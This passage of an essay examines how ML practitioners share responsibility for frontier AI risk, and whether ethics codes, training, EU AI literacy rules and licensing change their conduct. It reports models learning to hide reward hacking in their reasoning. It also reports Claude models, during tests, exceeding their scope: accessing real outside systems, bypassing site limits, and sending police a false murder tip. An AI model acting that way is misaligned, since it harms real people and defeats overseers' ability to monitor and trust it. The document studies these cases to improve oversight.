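Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had already reported in 2025 that penalising a model's reasoning could teach it to hide its cheating. Google's rule is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. An engineer can follow this rule without reading the research behind it, but somebody still has to check that a penalty doesn't reach the reasoning by mistake.

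Other effects are harder to anticipate. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments on open models in which the trainers used a common penalty that keeps a model from drifting too far from its starting point. The models learned to cheat while writing reasoning that read as if they were solving the problem. Cheating also led to serious misbehaviour in some other tests, but not consistently. A training engineer can't be expected to predict results that surprised the people who ran the experiments, but she can tell the monitoring team when she changes the scoring, so that they know to check the model again.

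### Taking hacking out of the training data

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed cyberattack material from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse. The Next Web reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model (*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, October 2026).

How effective the filter looks depends on the comparison. It doubled the share of the test that the model fails, from 9.5% to 19%. But the score still rose 48 points over the previous model's, and would have risen 57.5 without the filter, so the filter prevented about a sixth of the increase. This is perhaps unsurprising, because much of hacking is reading unfamiliar code and finding mistakes in it, and a model can learn that from ordinary programming.

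A company's leaders would normally decide whether to filter cyberattack material out of a model's training data, but data curators have a lot of influence over the result because they decide what counts as cyberattack material. For example, a guide to fixing a security flaw usually has to describe the flaw. If the curators remove such guides, the model becomes less useful to people defending computers, and if they keep them, it learns more about attacks.

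A curator can't make this choice well without knowing what the filter is for and what else protects the public. A filter that removes a sixth of the increase may be worth having as one of several safeguards, but it would be alarming if it were the only one. The curator also needs to know the test result, which comes from a different team, and the people deciding on release need to know that the filter leaves most of the skill in place.

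The release plan matters too. Moonshot published the model's weights in November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). A company can watch for attacks on a model it keeps on its own servers and cut off the users responsible, but it can't do that with a copy on someone else's computer, and whoever has the copy can train it further on any data. A curator who assumed the model would stay on the company's servers might reasonably accept a weaker filter than a curator who knew it would be published.

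### Tests that reached the real internet

Testers measure how well a model can hack by giving it a simulated network and asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data. They usually switch off the safeguards that would block its attempts, because otherwise the test would mostly measure the safeguards. This is reasonable as long as the model can't reach anything outside the simulated network.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests that a misconfiguration connected to the internet. An outside partner had built the tests, and Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access. Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

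The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had a similar problem, but it had deliberately switched on internet access, as was its standard practice for such tests. It has since changed that practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of AISI's 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

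Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes further cases from other evaluations and everyday use inside the company. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on what it could read. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. The company considers these cases much less severe than the earlier ones and says they had minimal impact. During one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false witness statement about an unsolved murder, and nobody noticed for two months (Loupia, 2026, *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests*). Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

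Different people made the decisions that mattered. In the four tests with the misconfiguration, an engineer at the partner company probably set up the connection, and somebody at Anthropic relied on it being closed. Each needed to know what the other was assuming. At AISI the open connection was a policy, so whoever set that policy is mainly responsible, not the person who ran the test.

Both also needed to know how the model was prone to misbehave. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two problems with the models' behaviour, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both problems in its system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. A tester who had read them would have had reason to worry about an open connection,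 even if it was standard practice.

### Someone else's module

All three cases involve people relying on each other's work without necessarily knowing it. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and universities for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), and found attitudes that make this more likely. Under guidelines on responsible AI, engineers should consider how their systems could cause harm. The engineers interviewed often thought this was outside their control, abilities or responsibility, and many saw it as a matter for the next or previous person in the chain.

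Modular design encourages this view. It lets an engineer use a component without knowing how it works inside, and nobody could build a large system without it. But the maker of a component can say that harm depends on how people use it, while the user can say that the problem was already in the component, and often both are partly right.

*Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) reviews why companies' ethical principles have had little effect on their work. One reason it gives is the way staff divide responsibility. Engineers may see their job as making one product good and safe, and expect managers or legal staff to deal with wider effects. Managers may see their duty as producing revenue. Ethicists brought in to consider the wider effects may have no real say. The paper recommends that companies agree on a concrete division of labour, which seems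 right, though agreeing on one is harder than recommending it.

Interviews with 27 people can't show how common these attitudes are, and the questions weren't about frontier risk. Engineers at a company whose chief executive talks about extinction may think differently. They may also have more reason to assume that a specialist is dealing with the risk, since their employer has a team for it.

Widder and Nafus criticise checklists that assume somebody can see and control the whole system. Drawing on the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, they suggest that people should instead answer for what they can see from their own position, including their relations with the people whose work comes before and after theirs. On this view, a training engineer needs to know who reads the text that her penalty affects, but she doesn't need a theory of how AI could go wrong.

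### The same minimum for everyone, or more for some?

The simplest approach would be to ask the same of everyone. The Tianjin guidelines do roughly this in biology by calling for training at all levels of a laboratory. An AI company could teach all its staff what the main kinds of frontier risk are, why models sometimes cheat, and how to report a problem. A two-hour session for 1,000 employees would take about one working year of staff time in total, which is little for a frontier developer.

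A common minimum of knowledge for every role has some advantages. People change teams, and someone who fixes the billing page this year may be working on training data the next. Problems also turn up in unexpected places. A customer support worker may be the first to read a complaint about an agent that did something it shouldn't have, and the complaint is wasted if she files it as a bug in the billing page.

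Deciding what to include is difficult. Companies' principles tend to be very general. Schiff and colleagues give the example of Google's "Be socially beneficial", which is too vague to guide an engineer's daily work. More practical material exists, but there is far too much of it. Schiff and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Jessica Morley and colleagues that found 106 tools and methods for responsible AI, many of them with little practical guidance. If everyone has to learn a little of everything, few people will learn what their own jobs require.

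Alternatively, the duty could grow with a person's influence over the model, closeness to frontier systems and access to information. This fits the duty to inquire, which depends on how likely learning more is to change what someone does. It also seems fairer. The engineer who sets up rewards for a frontier model would have to know a good deal, while the person maintaining the billing page would have to know very little beyond the common minimum.

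These three measures don't always match. Contract workers who label data for a frontier company are close to the model but have almost no influence over it, and some may not even know which model their labels will train. A university researcher can be far from any frontier system and still publish a method that every company adopts within a year. Closeness is therefore a poor substitute for influence. It may still be worth counting, because people near the model are more likely to see something go wrong, and reporting it doesn't take much influence if somebody is willing to listen.

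If people owe more the more they know, they have a reason to avoid finding out. It is better to base their duties on what they could easily find out, whether or not they have done so. If an employer keeps information from them, the employer should take on the part of the duty that depends on it.

In the penalty case, a shared minimum might have taught the training engineer that models sometimes cheat, but probably not which text her colleagues were monitoring. If duties grew with influence, she would have had to find that out. The two approaches can work together, with a short session for all staff and further requirements for particular jobs. A good model for those requirements is the old American rule for medical devices, under which workers were told what defects could result from doing their own jobs badly.

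### Leaving most of it to those who deploy

Some people think we shouldn't rely on developers for most of the protection. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will probably spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it by fairly familiar means. A model that writes a persuasive email often has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. The context in which the email is used shows this, so they would put the main defences against misuse downstream, in things like email filters and better-protected computers.

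If this is right, the people who put AI to use should do most of the learning. The hospital data scientist knows which patients the hospital treats and what a missed fracture would mean for them, while someone cleaning data for a general-purpose model can't know this for every hospital that might use it. Narayanan and Kapoor still think developers share the main responsibility for preventing accidents.

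The internet cases give this view some support. One of Claude's unintended actions exploited a basic software flaw that the server's owner could have fixed. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) reports that the false murder tip was marked as spam. An ordinary downstream defence may have worked better there than anything at Anthropic, where nobody noticed for two months.

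But these harms arose while AISI and Anthropic were testing the models or Anthropic's own staff were using them, not when a customer deployed them. One could reply that whoever gives a model live internet access has in effect deployed it, whatever they call it, and should accept a deployer's duties. That seems a sensible way to extend the view, but it puts much of the responsibility back on people at the company that built the model.

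The penalty case is harder for the view to accommodate. A hospital can't inspect Google's training runs, and however careful it was, it wouldn't discover that a model had learned to leave things out of its reasoning. Deployers can only protect people against dangers they can see or have been told about. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights can deploy it, including criminals, who won't carry out any duties. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly answer that potential victims should strengthen their defences, but it still seems odd to ask every hospital to improve its security while asking nothing of the curator who decides what goes into the filter.

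The weight this view deserves probably depends on the kind of risk. It works well for misuse that defenders can stop and for failures that depend on a particular setting. It works less well for faults in the model itself, and worst for harm so large that there would be no second chance to improve the defences.

### Asking researchers to look ahead

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika propose that researchers assess how their work affects extreme risks, and provide a form for doing so. Among other things, researchers have to explain how the work is supposed to reduce the risk and whether it also makes models more capable in general. The second question matters because many safety methods do both. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something unwanted, but also much more useful to somebody with bad intentions.

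The form suits safety research better than it suits most other work. A researcher who finds a way to train models with less memory would have trouble saying how it reduces extreme risk, because that was never its purpose. She could still say that it lets people train larger models for the same money. That may be all she knows, and what she should do about it is unclear, since cheaper training also helps hospitals and universities.

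The usual objection is that nobody can foresee the effects of basic research. For example, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017 as a better way to do tasks such as translation, and tested it mainly on translating English into German and French. A form about extreme risks would have wasted their time. Schiff and colleagues add that historians of science and technology have long known that it is hard to predict how people will use an invention.

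This is a strong objection to asking for predictions about distant effects, but it applies to much less of AI research than people sometimes suggest, because a good deal of the work isn't basic. Someone who trains a model to find flaws in software can foresee that it will find flaws for attackers too. Effects also become easier to foresee as evidence builds up. The first researchers to penalise a model's reasoning couldn't be sure what would happen, but anyone who did it after Baker and colleagues published their results could have read about the effects beforehand.

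Even careful people can only look for problems they know how to measure. Cheng points out that Google's earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, but outsiders didn't know this at its release because the benchmark for measuring it didn't exist yet. A duty to assess risk has to allow for this, perhaps by having researchers check again when a new test appears, as the ACM's code already does for systems whose risks nobody can predict.

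A fair version of Hendrycks and Mazeika's proposal might therefore limit the questions to the next step: who is likely to use the work first, what they would use it for, and whether similar work has caused trouble before. Most researchers could answer these in an hour. Neither this version nor the longer form would help researchers foresee the impact of another transformer.

### What each role would need to know

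No standard sets out what each role in machine learning should know about frontier risk. The table is a synthesis based on the cases above, the rule for medical devices, and Widder and Nafus's idea that people should answer for what they can see from their own position. It gives one important failure for each role, though most roles could cause several.

| Role | A failure it could cause | What the person needs to know to notice | Whom to tell |
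|---|---|---|---|
| Training engineer | A penalty hides bad behaviour instead of reducing it | Which outputs the scoring covers, and who else relies on them | The monitoring team and the head of the training run |
| Data curator | A filter misses dangerous material or stops working | What the filter is for, how much it achieves and how the company will release the model | The evaluation team and whoever approves the release |
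| Evaluator | A test affects real systems | What the test can reach, and which safeguards are off | The security team, and the developer if the evaluator works elsewhere |
| Open-weight adapter | Further training weakens the model's safeguards | Which safeguards the original model had, and whether they still work | Customers and the original developer |
| Academic researcher | A published method is easy to misuse | Who is likely to use it first, and what similar work has led to | Co-authors, the university and affected developers, before publication |
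| Hospital data scientist | The system misses problems in a group of patients | Which patients the developer tested it on, and how the hospital's patients differ | The hospital's safety lead and the supplier |

The adapter can fail without bad intentions. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that further training on harmless data could weaken a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Somebody who trains a model to answer questions about gardening might not think to check whether it will now explain how to make a poison. Cooper and colleagues note that the original developer may also share responsibility for harm from using a model in the wrong place if they didn't specify what it was for.

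The entries under "whom to tell" are probably the weakest part of the table. A training engineer at a large company can contact the monitoring team directly. An adapter who downloaded a model from a public website may have no contact at the company that made it, and the company may have no reason to answer. Most universities have nobody whose job is to judge whether an academic researcher's method could be dangerous, since their review committees mainly protect research participants and oversee laboratory safety. Institutions would have to create these contacts before anyone could fill in those cells properly.

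None of the rows requires an opinion on how likely a catastrophe is, so someone who thinks the risk is overblown could accept every entry. The hospital data scientist's row doesn't involve frontier risk. She might need to know more if she used a model that could take actions on the hospital's computers, because parts of the evaluator's row would then apply to her.

### Trying the evaluator's row on the 2026 incidents

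If an engineer at Anthropic's evaluation partner had received the evaluator's row before the first of the four misconfigured tests, she would have known that the cyber safeguards were off and that she had to find out what the test could reach. She couldn't have learned this from the instructions, which described a closed simulation, so she would have had to check from inside the test environment whether it could connect to anything outside. This routine check might well have prevented all four incidents.

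If she hadn't checked, someone at Anthropic could still have noticed the problem afterwards, but finding such incidents turned out to be difficult. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The search missed some transcripts, and the company discovered a fourth incident in August, seven months after it happened. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, using an initial filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. A person spending a minute on each of those would have needed more than 75 working years. The scan found no other cases as serious.

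The row is therefore most useful before the test begins. An evaluator can't read through millions of runs, so whether anyone later finds out what happened depends on an automated search whose weaknesses she probably doesn't know. A useful addition to the row would be that she could ask the people who run the search what it covers. She also has two companies to tell, and the row is written as if she knows someone at the other one. If all her messages to Anthropic go through an account manager, a warning about the network might take days to reach anyone who understands it.

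The row would have helped much less at AISI. The testers already knew that the model could reach the internet, because they had arranged it, and that the safeguards were off, so someone who had learned everything in the row would have had nothing to report. They also needed to know that Claude models had previously been willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The row should therefore include the known problems of the model being tested, which an evaluator can usually find in the developer's published reports. Knowing them would give her a reason to question the standard practice, although only the institute could change it.

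It would also be safer to apply this row to anyone who gives a model live internet access, whatever their job title. Loupia describes the task that led to the police tip as mundane, and someone running a mundane test of web browsing may not think of it as security work. They might not read guidance addressed to people who test hacking skills. Applied this way, the row would cover the browsing test, an engineer using Claude for everyday work inside the company, and a hospital data scientist who connects a model to the booking system.

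## Do training and codes of ethics change what practitioners do?

A company could teach its training engineers everything in their row of the table in an afternoon. One of them might learn that colleagues read the model's reasoning to look for cheating, come to think this is important, and write on the feedback form that she would warn those colleagues before changing the scoring. She may still not warn them when it is late on a Thursday and a training run is about to start.

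Training or a code of ethics could change what practitioners know, their attitudes, what they say they would do, and what they actually do. A company mainly wants to change the last of these, but it is much the hardest to observe, so most research on codes and courses measures one or more of the other three.

### Reading a code before deciding

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether seeing the ACM's code changes developers' decisions. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined having just joined a company as a lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM's code, and saw a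 short version of the code with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short cases, most based on questions programmers had posted online, and for each case either chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' decisions in any of the 11 cases. In one case, which resembled the Volkswagen scandal, participants had to say whether they would write software to cheat a test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 said they would, as did 21 of the 56 who hadn't. Overall, an alarming 40% of the professionals said they would write it.

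The experiment could have missed a moderate effect. On a question like that one, the two groups of professionals would have had to differ by about 19 percentage points for the result to be significant, and by more after allowing for the number of questions. The comparison group had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested what the text of a code adds to such a statement. It also measured only what people said they would do. But people are probably more scrupulous on a questionnaire than under a deadline, so if reading a code doesn't change their answers, reading it alone seems unlikely to change their work.

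Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with developers. It was a variation on a 1998 study of business students by Margaret Anne Cleek and Sherry Lynn Leonard, who also found no effect. But McNamara and colleagues cite six older studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code of ethics, so the wider evidence is mixed.

### Codes that somebody enforces

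Defenders of codes can reply that a code can also give employees a reason to refuse an order and managers a standard for discipline, so its effect need not come from a single reading. Some evidence for this view comes from Jennifer Kish-Gephart and colleagues, who in 2010 combined some thirty years of research on unethical decisions at work. Simply having a code made no detectable difference once they accounted for other features of the organisation, but people made fewer unethical choices where the organisation enforced its code.

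Most of that research used surveys, and companies that enforce their codes may differ in other ways, such as hiring more careful people. Still, the pattern is plausible, and it would explain why the ACM's code has so little effect, since the ACM can do nothing to a developer who isn't a member. An employer is better placed to enforce a rule such as "tell the monitoring team before changing the scoring", and could have somebody check that this has happened before a run starts.

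The same experiment also offers weak evidence that a story may work better than a list of principles. Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked whether the cases reminded them of anything in the news. None of the 19 had chosen to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, but the students weren't randomly assigned to hear the story, and those who follow engineering scandals may be more cautious anyway. An AI company could test the idea by telling half of its new engineers about Google's misapplied penalty and seeing which engineers check what their own scoring covers.

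### What ethics courses achieve

Researchers have studied ethics courses much more than codes, partly because American funders require researchers to take the courses. In 2009 Alison Antes and colleagues combined 26 evaluations of ethics teaching in the sciences and found a modest average benefit of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. An effect of that size would put the average trained person ahead of about 66% of untrained people on whatever the evaluation measured. *Are Ethics Training Programs Improving?* (2017), by Logan Watts and colleagues, combined 66 studies covering 106 courses and 10,069 participants. It reported a sizable average benefit of about half a standard deviation, and considerable improvement over the previous decade.

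Business schools seem to have done worse. *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* (2009) found that the 25 programmes it covered had a minimal effect on ethical perceptions, behaviour or awareness.

Antes and colleagues found that the better courses used real cases, got participants talking and let them practise making decisions. Across ethics programmes in many fields, teaching a process for making professional decisions has had an average effect of about 0.50, compared with 0.31 for general discussion. This suggests that giving a training engineer last year's mistaken penalty and asking her to find the fault would probably help her more than an hour's discussion of whether AI is dangerous.

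There is less agreement about whether to teach ethics in a separate course or within existing ones. In the 2009 analysis, the more successful courses were separate seminars. In other research, both approaches made students feel more capable of acting on their values, with no advantage for the separate course. Neither improved students' moral judgement or their knowledge of the rules.

These averages also combine results from quizzes, questions about attitudes, and hypothetical cases. *Effective strategies for research integrity training*, a later review of 75 effects from 30 studies, concludes that researchers should analyse such outcomes separately. This matters for an employer because a course could raise quiz scores a great deal without changing anyone's habits, and still have a respectable average.

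### The few studies of conduct

The results are less encouraging when researchers look for changes in conduct. *Magnitude and Factors Associated with Research Misconduct at a Public University*, a survey of researchers in Ethiopia, found no statistically significant link between earlier ethics training and misconduct. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't show whether training works. The paper also notes that studies elsewhere have had conflicting results.

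*Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* describes a short writing exercise meant to make researchers apply their own ethical standards more consistently. The exercise didn't make them less willing to use questionable practices, such as leaving out inconvenient results, and if anything it seems to have backfired, perhaps by prompting some of them to rationalise. The article adds that ethics training has sometimes left people overconfident about handling problems, and suggests that reforming institutions may work better than reforming individuals. An engineer would be a danger if such training made her so confident that she stopped asking colleagues for help.

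The best evidence that teaching can change conduct comes from research on classes about the ethics of eating meat. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues randomly assigned university students to classes on this subject or on another topic, then looked at their food purchases. In the first trial, the share of larger purchases that included meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who took the meat class and stayed at 52% among the others. *Teaching epistemic integrity to promote reliable scientific communication* reports that a second trial also found a decrease.

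Seven percentage points is a substantial change for one class. But choosing lunch is an easy case, because the students could act on what they had learned the same day, with little inconvenience and without anyone's permission. An engineer who wants to delay a training run needs her manager to agree, and her colleagues may lose a week. The trials do suggest that teaching works better when it is about a specific act that people can do themselves, and warning the monitoring team is such an act.

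### Ethics inside computing courses

Some universities teach ethics within technical courses so that students learn about the problems along with the methods. *Teaching Probabilistic Machine Learning in the Liberal Arts* (Yacoby, 2026) describes such a course at Wellesley College. Students design models for an imaginary hospital in space, and the class pairs each new method with a real case that casts doubt on its value. The ethics sessions focus on failures of whole systems, because lessons about individual failings can encourage technologists to see themselves as lone saviours.

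Twelve of the 16 students completed a survey. All 12 felt better prepared to take part in public discussion of AI, and nine said that the ethics material had improved their understanding of the mathematics. The second result is encouraging, given concerns that ethics takes time away from technical content. But there was no comparison group, the survey measured only students' opinions of the course, and students who choose an elective tend to like it.

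Larger evaluations have found similar results. In 2023, Matthew Kopec and colleagues reported that ethics modules in computer science courses at Northeastern University had a positive effect on students' moral attitudes, and that students felt better prepared for ethical problems in their careers. Nobody has followed such students into jobs to see whether they behave differently. That would be difficult, since researchers would have to wait years and then find a way to observe them at work.

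Most students never take a course like these. Yacoby cites several reviews showing that the vast majority of undergraduate courses in AI, machine learning, statistics and data science leave out ethics. Many computing students don't have to study AI at all. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (Cowit, Tadimalla and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey by the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments and companies. Sixty per cent of the departments that replied didn't require an AI course for their general computing degree. Only 56 of the 149 departments replied. The figures are from around 2024, so the share without a requirement may well have fallen since.

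Neither curriculum guidelines nor accreditation rules ensure that computing students learn about the risk of losing control of AI. The ACM and two other societies publish guidelines for computer science degrees. The latest edition, from 2023, has a subject area on society and ethics and includes the social effects of AI as a topic, but universities can ignore it. ABET, the accrediting body, has more influence. Recent editions of its general criteria for computing degrees require graduates to be able to make informed judgements based on legal and ethical principles, and require the curriculum to cover the effects of computing on individuals, organisations and society. A department could meet both requirements by teaching privacy and copyright, without mentioning loss of control.

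Cowit and colleagues consulted 202 experts in 32 discussion groups, who wanted ethics taught throughout the AI curriculum. Finding people to teach it would be hard, because 95% of the departments in the earlier survey named a shortage of teaching staff as their main obstacle to offering more AI courses. A new requirement would also take years to have much effect on the workforce, and it would not affect people who have already graduated or who came to machine learning from physics or biology.

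### Naming a risk and spotting one

Students may also learn to name risks without learning to spot them. For *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) surveyed 139 people between November 2024 and February 2025, nearly all of them students and most of them in computer science or data science. Participants rated their concern about 12 named risks, such as privacy and bias, from 1 to 5. They then read descriptions of ten uses of AI, such as a smart-home assistant that learns its owner's habits, and rated how risky each use was. The descriptions didn't mention any particular risk.

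Concern averaged 3.70 for the named risks and was lower for the scenarios. The paper gives two averages for the scenarios, 2.98 and 3.10, but the ratings for the individual scenarios support the lower one. Concern about privacy was 3.98 when the survey named it and 3.14 in the smart-home assistant scenario. Yu and colleagues conclude that knowing about risks in the abstract doesn't fully carry over to recognising them in context.

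That is one explanation, but someone very worried about privacy could still reasonably consider a smart-home assistant a mild case. The comparison would be more convincing if the study had asked students to write down what might go wrong in each scenario. The study also didn't measure the effect of any course.

The differences between fields of study are more suggestive. Data science students rated the risk of AI-enabled public surveillance at 2.63 on average, while students outside computer and data science rated it at 3.74. The computing and data science students were also more willing to adopt the technologies in general. Yu and colleagues suspect that familiarity makes people feel more in control than they are, but perhaps people who are keen on technology choose to study it. The comparison group had only 23 students, who were recruited by friends or classmates.

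Loss of control was not among the 12 named risks, but a talk at Harvard in March 2026 was almost entirely about it. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argued in a book he co-wrote that superhuman AI would kill everyone, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

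*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed the audience before and after the event. These people were unusually worried to begin with. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. That overstates the change, because people chose from broad ranges. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answers.

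Newcomers changed their answers the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject gave a higher answer afterwards, and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two gave a lower answer and none gave a higher one. Field's short readings produced no clear change, so an hour with a speaker may be more persuasive. But the Harvard audience may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, and nobody asked them again a month later to see whether the change had lasted.

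It is also unclear whether an employer should want this result. The newcomers became much more confident and more worried after an hour spent mainly on one person's case. A training engineer who now thinks disaster is 70% likely still doesn't know who reads the text her penalty applies to. She may be more willing to find out, which would be useful, but the survey measured only opinions.

### Asking before the work starts

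Another approach is to make people answer questions about a particular piece of work, without trying to change their general attitudes. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical aspects and possible effects on society. Authors who thought this didn't apply to their work could say so.

Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues analysed a sample of the statements and found that authors discussed bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, some in specific terms and some very vaguely. In 2021 the organisers replaced the statement with a checklist that asked whether authors had discussed potential negative effects on society, and also covered matters such as reproducibility. The change seems to have been partly a response to authors who had found such an open question hard to answer. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues,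 who collected all the 2020 statements, concluded that such a requirement needs the right incentives, clear expectations and more guidance.

A checklist is easier to complete than a paragraph about the dangers of the research, but also easier to complete without thinking. Both come late, because researchers have usually finished the work by the time they submit a paper. At that point, either one can change little except how they present it.

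Researchers who apply to a grant programme that participates in Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review must complete the review before they receive the money. They write a statement describing the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of academics from several fields comments on the statement and may ask for changes. The review covers some of the long-range effects that ordinary review boards have to ignore.

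Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who set up the review, studied its first year with a large AI grant programme. All the researchers in the evaluation were willing to submit future projects to it, and 58% said it had influenced their research design. The sample was small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. Researchers who depend on a programme for money may also be reluctant to criticise it. Even so, this evidence is closer to conduct than almost anything else in the literature on AI ethics, because researchers go on to carry out their designs.

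An AI company could do the same with computing time instead of grants. An engineer who wants to start a training run would write down which outputs her scoring covers, and the run wouldn't start until the monitoring team had replied. This would work even if she had forgotten the course. The review could become a formality, as some reviews of medical research have, but the monitoring team has its own reason to read her answer carefully, because a mistake would spoil its evidence.

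### A legal duty to teach

Since February 2025, Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers and deployers of AI systems to teach their staff "AI literacy". The Act defines this as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to make informed use of AI and to be aware of its opportunities, its risks and the harm it can cause. Providers develop AI systems and put them on the market, while deployers use them at work. The duty applies to both regardless of size or industry, and it covers contractors as well as employees.

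The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from 2025, says that an organisation should at least make sure its staff have a general understanding of AI, consider whether it develops systems or only uses them, work out the risks of those systems, and fit the teaching to what staff already know. Staff who use ChatGPT to write advertisements should know, for instance, that it can make things up. Asking staff to read the instructions will often not be enough, but employers don't have to test anyone, issue certificates or appoint an AI officer.

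In November 2025 the Commission proposed to drop companies' legal duty on AI literacy (William Fry, *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals*, 2025). It estimated that this would save businesses €222.75 million, more than half of the maximum annual saving it expected from all its changes to the Act (Niestadt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, briefing for the European Parliament, 2026). Telecoms companies supported the change, while consumer groups, data protection authorities and a European doctors' organisation opposed it.

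The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is a compromise. It keeps a duty on companies but weakens it, on the grounds that a strict duty wouldn't suit every organisation and would burden small firms in particular.

| Version | Who has to act | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Original, applied from February 2025 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure, as best they can, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" |
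| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | The Commission and member states | Encourage providers and deployers to take measures |
| Amended law, July 2026 | Providers and deployers, with help from the Commission and member states | Take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" |

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, also highlights a new sentence under which employers need not guarantee any individual's level of AI literacy. Employers must still make an effort, as they already had to under the original duty of best efforts. No national authority ever enforced that original duty, because supervision was due to start only in August 2026, days after the amendment.

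Enforcement is likely to be light. Cabral (2025) points out that the AI Act sets no fine for breaching Article 4, although authorities have other powers. Before the amendment, the Commission said that member states could set penalties in national law, and that a penalty would be more likely if poor training had led to an incident. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, similarly warns in *AI literacy* that a lack of literacy can count as a breach of an organisation's duty of care, especially if somebody is harmed, and it recommends keeping records of any training. This gives companies a good reason to record who attended training, but little reason to check whether it changed how anyone works.

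The duty fits the hospital data scientist better than the training engineer. If the data scientist works in the EU, her employer has to take account of what she knows, where the system will be used and which patients it will affect. That is close to her row of the table. But according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, the Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market. So the training engineer's employer may well have to teach her about the coding assistant she uses, but not about the model she is training.

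Even where Article 4 applies, the Commission thought that people with a degree or experience in AI development would normally count as literate without further training. It added that employers should still ask whether these people know all the risks of the organisation's systems and how to reduce them, which is the useful question for the training engineer.

But Article 4, unlike the old American rule for medical devices, doesn't require the company to tell her what could go wrong if she did her job badly.

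## Should AI practitioners be licensed or certified?

A training engineer who ignores everything in her company's course can still start the next training run, because nobody outside the company decides who may do her job. Licensing would change that by making it illegal to do the job without the state's permission. Certification is voluntary. A certificate shows that someone has met a professional body's standard, and an employer can require one or ignore it.

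### Who would need a licence

*AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) makes the fullest case for licensing AI engineers. Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, begins with the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out in 2020 to help hospitals with COVID-19. A review of 62 models for reading chest images found none fit for clinical use, and many of the errors were basic. For example, some developers had used scans of children as examples of patients without the disease, so their models learned to tell children from adults. Under Sharma's proposal, an engineer who made that kind of mistake in a commercial product could lose the right to build another.

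Under Sharma's proposal, a federal board of practitioners and members of the public would decide what counts as AI engineering and who is competent to do it. The board would hear complaints and work with the professional associations to set technical and ethical standards. Sharma would exempt research laboratories and loose open-source communities, on the grounds that a doctor studying new treatments in a laboratory isn't practising medicine. But many of the COVID models came from academic papers, so the licence requirement would have applied only once somebody turned one into a product.

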